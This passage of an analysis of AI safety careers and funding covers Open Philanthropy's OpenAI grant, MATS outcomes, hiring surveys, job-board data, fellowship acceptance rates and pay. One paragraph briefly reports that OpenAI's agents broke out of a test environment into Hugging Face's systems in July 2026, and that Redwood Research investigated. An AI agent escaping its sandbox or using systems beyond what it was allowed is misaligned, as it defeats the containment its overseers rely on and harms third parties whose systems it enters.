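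The grant was very large for its time. Later that year the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI didn't much need the money, and that it gained the public support of a funder known for caring about safety.

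Years later, people still disagree about what the grant did. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had discussed the decision with Karnofsky said OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. The commenter thought it would probably have raised its next funding sooner or received more from its other donors. The commenter also said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to prove what any one board member changed.

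Another commenter replied that research is partly luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1% chance that each ball is a breakthrough. If OpenAI had no other money, the $30 million grant would give it a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If it already had $100 million, the grant would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it could draw on the $1 billion that its first donors reportedly promised, the grant would make almost no difference. So how much the grant sped up AI progress, the harm that critics blame on it, depends on how much money OpenAI could otherwise have raised. If it could have raised plenty, the grant's value depended almost entirely on the board seat.

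Karnofsky later gave up the seat because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped start Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had planned informal yearly reviews and a deeper one after three years, with questions such as whether the partnership had changed anything OpenAI did. In May 2026 a commenter on Muehlhauser's post was still calling for public reflection on what had gone wrong.

Funders talk about their failures mostly in general terms. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted grants based on poor judgment or faulty research. Others regretted grants that did harm, such as those for advocacy that caused a political backlash or weak research that discredited a promising approach. 80,000 Hours does not name the grants, so readers can't tell which warning signs the grantmakers missed. Funders have reasons to protect their grantees, but this means outsiders hear much more detail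 about successes than failures.

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that some early grants were old enough to show their effects. He later gave MATS as the example for AI. MATS received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a students' side project, and its first group had five fellows. It now trains several groups of around 100 a year, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS.

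This growth is impressive, but it doesn't show how many of those people MATS brought into the field. The programme accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and people that strong might have found safety jobs anyway. If 60% of them would have done so, MATS changed the careers of about 20% of its fellows rather than 80%. MATS could estimate this better by comparing its fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected.

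Some grants have publicly visible results. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood Research, which had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to The Next Web. Without the grant, OpenAI might have hired a commercial security firm, which would have depended on OpenAI for its fee.

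## Surveys of employers, vacancies and pay

Muehlhauser's complaint that there are too few grantmakers is one of many reports of unfilled jobs in AI safety. Most of these reports are based on a few dozen responses, and they cover information security and safety research much better than standards, forecasting or policy.

### What employers say they lack

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. Asked where the field should do more outreach, they put information security experts first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students. Security experts ranked first among governance specialists and joint first among technical specialists. The answers don't measure vacancies, and most respondents were people the organisers already knew.

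In later surveys, general skills ranked ahead of technical ones. For Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 leaders in effective altruism rated skills from 1 to 7. Leadership and strategy averaged 6.8, and government and policy expertise also scored highly. Most technical skills scored lower, with forecasting among the lowest. The question covered the whole movement, including global health and animal welfare, so the low score for forecasting is weak evidence about AI governance. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI said they found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

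MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, mainly about technical safety. Employers had plenty of junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. In the smaller number of interviews about governance, the problem was instead that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. This qualifies 80,000 Hours' claim that technical skill is scarce in government, because an engineer who knows nothing about government may not be what an agency needs.

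Policy organisations publish almost nothing about their hiring. The fullest public account, *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), reports interviews with "a small number" of people who hire for research groups, think tanks and AI companies. All of them wanted staff who could turn a broad aim into a concrete proposal for a particular institution. Two more people, speaking about technical governance work, said the field lacked researchers who could make a vague question, such as how good decentralised training will get, precise enough to answer. Much of this is now three years old, and outsiders have no newer data to check it against.

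Standards writers hardly appear in these results. In December 2023 a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy listed a dozen kinds of people the funder might help move into AI governance, including technology policy experts with experience in setting standards. The list drew on conversations with governance experts, but it doesn't show that anyone had jobs for them.

### What employers advertise

Job advertisements are better evidence than opinions, because an employer who advertises a post usually has money for it. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses posts that 80,000 Hours listed on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each post with the main skills it requires.

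| Employer | Posts | Security | Software engineering | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 49% | 39% | 37% | 14% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Under 24% | 24% | 48% | 55% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Under 21% | Under 21% | 47% | 30% |
| Universities | 229 | 20% | Under 20% | 86% | 22% |
| All employers, including others | 3,654 | 19% | 21% | 43% | 24% |

AI companies account for 314 of the 683 security posts. At all other employers, only about 12% of posts need security skills. Someone who trains in security is therefore quite likely to work at an AI company, where another applicant might have done much the same work in their place.

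80,000 Hours lists only posts that it thinks could do a lot of good, so the 49% partly reflects its own view that security matters and does not describe AI companies' hiring as a whole. More than half of the public-sector posts came from a single employer, Britain's AI Security Institute. Only 20 of the other 171 public-sector posts needed software engineering, which suggests that ordinary government bodies advertise few jobs for programmers. The board also has no tags for standards, forecasting or grantmaking, so the analysis can't measure demand for three of the four lines of work.

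80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that most advertised jobs are for people with one to nine years of experience. Fewer are for beginners or senior staff, although employers often say they would love to hire people with long experience. Zurek suspects that organisations fill senior jobs through personal contacts, which could explain why they advertise so few.

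In August 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed two standards jobs, one for a researcher at Security Level 5, an organisation that works on protection against state attackers, and one for a team member working on a standard called AIUC-1. Another Security Level 5 listing combined security and standards work in a single role, which involved designing data-centre defences, attacking them in tests, and working on security standards with companies and government.

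### More fellows than posts

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. In 2025, about 600 did technical work and about 500 did other work, such as governance and advocacy. A commenter thought the count missed dozens of organisations, and by spring 2026 nobody had published a reliable newer one.

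By one estimate from that spring, technical research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the workforce in the 2025 count. If the field kept growing by 40% a year, it would add about 440 jobs in 2026, or one for every five fellows, so not every programme could match MATS, which reports that over 80% of its former fellows work in the field. But the 2025 count is probably too low, some people take more than one fellowship, and the field may be growing faster now that Coefficient has nearly tripled its AI giving.

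Fellowships have become much harder to enter. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received offers in summer 2026. Offer rates that summer were lower in governance than in empirical research. The technical governance track made offers to 20 of 373 applicants (5.4%) and the policy and strategy track to 17 of 445 (3.8%), compared with 107 of 1,683 (6.4%) for empirical research. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these counts overlap. Pivotal, another research fellowship, accepts about 3%, and many programmes accept fewer.

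These rates are per application rather than per person, so they exaggerate how hard it is to get an offer. Someone who applies to ten programmes, with an independent 3% chance at each, has a 26% chance of at least one offer. But the chances aren't independent, because if the programmes all select for the same qualities, a strong applicant may receive several offers and a weak one none.

Very few programmes train people for the careers compared here, so most people will have to learn the work in another job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts several dozen programmes into technical research, policy and governance, and generalist work, but has no column for security, standards, forecasting or grantmaking. Its author used an AI model to fill in the grid and calls the result "somewhat vibes based". Among the exceptions, MATS included security in its autumn 2026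 fellowship, and 80,000 Hours lists Ambitious Impact's course on philanthropy and the Astra Fellowship as offering some training for grantmakers. In Europe, StandICT.eu pays experts to take part in standards work.

### Skills, routes and pay

| Career | Main skills | Time to a first post | Routes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | Network or hardware security, cryptography, attacking systems | Can apply at once with experience; probably years without it | A security job elsewhere; a few fellowships |
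| Technical standards | Technical depth, test design, precise drafting | Can join a committee fairly quickly; a paid post may take longer | A national standards body; an employer that takes part |
| Forecasting | Statistics, data collection, knowledge of AI | Can publish forecasts at once; a paid post may take longer | A public record of forecasts; research fellowships |
| Grantmaking | Knowledge of the field, judgment of people and plans, clear writing | Usually after another job; a few start straight after graduate school | Safety or policy work, investing, research management |
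| Technical safety research | Machine learning, programming, choosing good research questions | Often after one or more fellowships | Research fellowships; postgraduate study |
| Non-technical policy work | Knowledge of institutions, writing, building relationships | One to three years of policy experience is often enough | Internships, policy fellowships, legal work |

The leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 gave the figure of one to three years for policy work. They counted drafting responses to public consultations and learning how legislation works as relevant experience. They also said a short course or fellowship could give a skilled person enough background in AI for most jobs outside technical research.

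Pay depends more on the employer than on the line of work. In August 2026 the Commerce Department offered $121,785 to $187,093 a year for a senior specialist at CAISI. The specialist would test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and brief officials on the results. A fellow at MATS receives $5,000 a month, an annual rate of $60,000, plus housing and meals. According to 80,000 Hours, AI companies pay security staff a lot, and even nonprofits and small companies can match ordinary security salaries. Security engineers who move into governance may therefore give up less pay than other technical workers who do.

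| Career | Pay | Citizenship and clearance | Main employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | High at AI companies; lower in government, as in the CAISI post | The right to work in the US or UK helps; a clearance opens more jobs | AI companies, security firms, think tanks, government institutes |
| Technical standards | Usually the salary of whoever sends the expert | Entry through a national body; limits on some government posts | Companies, consultancies, NIST, Security Level 5 |
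| Forecasting | Varies by employer | Few limits outside government | Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI Futures Project |
| Grantmaking | Varies by foundation | Few limits at foundations | Coefficient Giving, smaller funds, governments |
| Technical safety research | Highest at AI companies | Mainly the right to work in the country | AI companies, nonprofits, universities, government institutes |
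| Non-technical policy work | Well below technical pay at AI companies | Some government posts require citizenship, and some a clearance | Governments, think tanks, advocacy groups |

Location also limits the choice, because much policy work requires living in Washington or Brussels. A good candidate in Warsaw or Chicago may have to move before finding out whether the work suits them. 80,000 Hours also warns that jobs which depend on government funding or political appointments are less secure than technical jobs in industry. This warning is relevant to applicants to CAISI, which still lacked a permanent leader in November.

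### Why security experience matters so much

80,000 Hours recommends AI security mainly to people who already work in security. A newcomer to AI can learn most of the necessary background through self-study or on the job, because it is largely conceptual, but learning to think like an attacker takes longer. Most leaders of AI safety organisations know a lot about AI but have little practical security experience, so these organisations often have no one who can teach this skill, and a new employee may get little useful feedback.

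The shortage is worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. 80,000 Hours suggests that people early in their careers should learn one narrow subject, such as a particular method of verifying hardware, rather than the whole field.

Short forecasts for AI progress strengthen this advice. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that a person's work stops being useful, perhaps because AI can do it or because the decisions it was meant to influence have already been made. Someone who trains for n years before starting has to become more productive by a factor of

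1 ÷ (1 − h)ⁿ

to make up for the delay. This assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year and that retirement is far off. At h = 20% (an invented figure), a machine-learning graduate who spends three years learning security has to become almost twice as productive as they would be if they started work now. A network engineer who spends three months learning about AI has to gain only about 6%. At h = 5%, the graduate needs a gain of just 17%, and at h = 40% the graduate would have to become 4.6 times as productive.

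Someone who isn't sure how fast AI will progress shouldn't just use the middle figure. Suppose h is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. The person would have about 20 useful years in the slow future and 2.5 in the fast one, so most of the expected useful years are in the slow future. Three years of training is then worthwhile if it makes the person about 27% more productive. But if a year of work in the fast future is worth ten times as much, because more depends on it, training has to double the person's productivity. The choice therefore depends on how much one person could achieve in a short, critical period as well as on when that period comes. The AI Futures Project's forecast that AI will probably match the best researchers in 2027 doesn't settle the choice, particularly since the project has moved its dates both earlier and later within a year.

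### Which skills will last

AI may also change which skills are worth learning. Employers told MATS Research that they expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years. Senior engineers already get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code, which juniors often accept and someone has to rewrite later. In 2024, when MATS staff interviewed 31 people for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, the large AI companies mainly wanted experienced researchers who could run experiments quickly. They still wanted such people in late 2025 but expected AI to take over much of the work. Employers now put more weight on choosing good questions, judging AI's work and explaining results to officials.

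This is a problem for beginners, who normally learn judgment by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. It could also leave employers short of senior staff in a few years, though they may not care if their forecasts are short enough.

Anthropic's Mythos raises the same question for security. If a model can find thousands of software flaws, a person who spends three years learning to find them by hand may finish with hardly any jobs to apply for. 80,000 Hours points out that nobody yet knows whether such models will help attackers or defenders more. Some other security skills look safer. Of the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND listed, 12 involve physical access or human intelligence, such as a break-in or a bribe, and a model that reads code does little to prevent those. Somebody also has to decide which flaws to fix first and persuade engineers to install the patches, but this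 takes judgment about a particular organisation, which again favours people with experience.

### Shortages and mass rejection

Many applicants doubt claims of shortages. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, complained that every new job opening seems to attract hundreds of candidates with excellent credentials, and that this doesn't look like a neglected field. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, a job seeker describes applying for about 25 roles linked to effective altruism, each of which had hundreds of candidates, and one more than 1,200.

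The usual reply is that good credentials don't make someone right for a particular job, which often requires an unusual mix of skills and a close knowledge of the field. Organisations also can't absorb everyone who is good enough. If a senior researcher can supervise three juniors, an organisation with four senior researchers can take only twelve. The interviews by MATS Research support this. Employers with nobody free to train a newcomer choose people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. Such a field can be short of senior people while having far too many junior ones.

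This doesn't explain why experienced people also struggle to get hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with seven people involved in hiring and 18 professionals trying to enter the field, who averaged 15 years of experience. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Several applicants said that organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, reported repeatedly hearing that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. Yet employers had told 80,000 Hours that people with policy experience were among the hardest to find.

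Employers and recruiters disagreed about the quality of applicants. One manager regularly found at least 20 people in each round who looked ready for the next stage. Another organisation found that people with impressive records did surprisingly badly when they tried the work, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Recruiters also met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Most of the professionals in the study had responded to an earlier article about the same problem, so their experiences may have been worse than is typical.

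Selective hiring takes up a lot of applicants' time. If each of the 670 applicants for one job spent four hours on the form, together they spent 2,680 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A longer search is worthwhile only if it finds someone much better than the person the organisation could have hired sooner.

### What a shortage measures

The leaders in the Rethink Priorities survey tried to put a price on that difference by saying how much money their organisation would need to receive to be equally happy with a worse result.

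| Average answer | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

On these figures, hiring the first choice rather than the second adds only about a third of the value of filling the post. Someone who gets a job and treats its whole value as their own contribution therefore overestimates that contribution by a factor of about three, even before counting what the runner-up does instead. The estimates are rough, because answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, a few high answers pull up the averages, and some respondents found the questions hard to understand. Not all respondents were talking about AI, either.

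Employers' answers measure what a hire is worth to the organisation, not to society. A company that can't find security engineers has a shortage whether it needs them to protect a dangerous model or its advertising revenue. A think tank may urgently need a researcher even if no official will read the resulting report. Scarcity does make a worker harder to replace, which raises C in the earlier formula, but it is no evidence about A, the chance that an institution acts, and little evidence about I, the improvement the work would bring.

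Employers can also fail to report a need because they have no money to meet it. Civil-society groups can't afford to hire many people to work on European standards, so a survey of vacancies would show almost no demand for engineers from them, even though one more engineer may make the most difference there.
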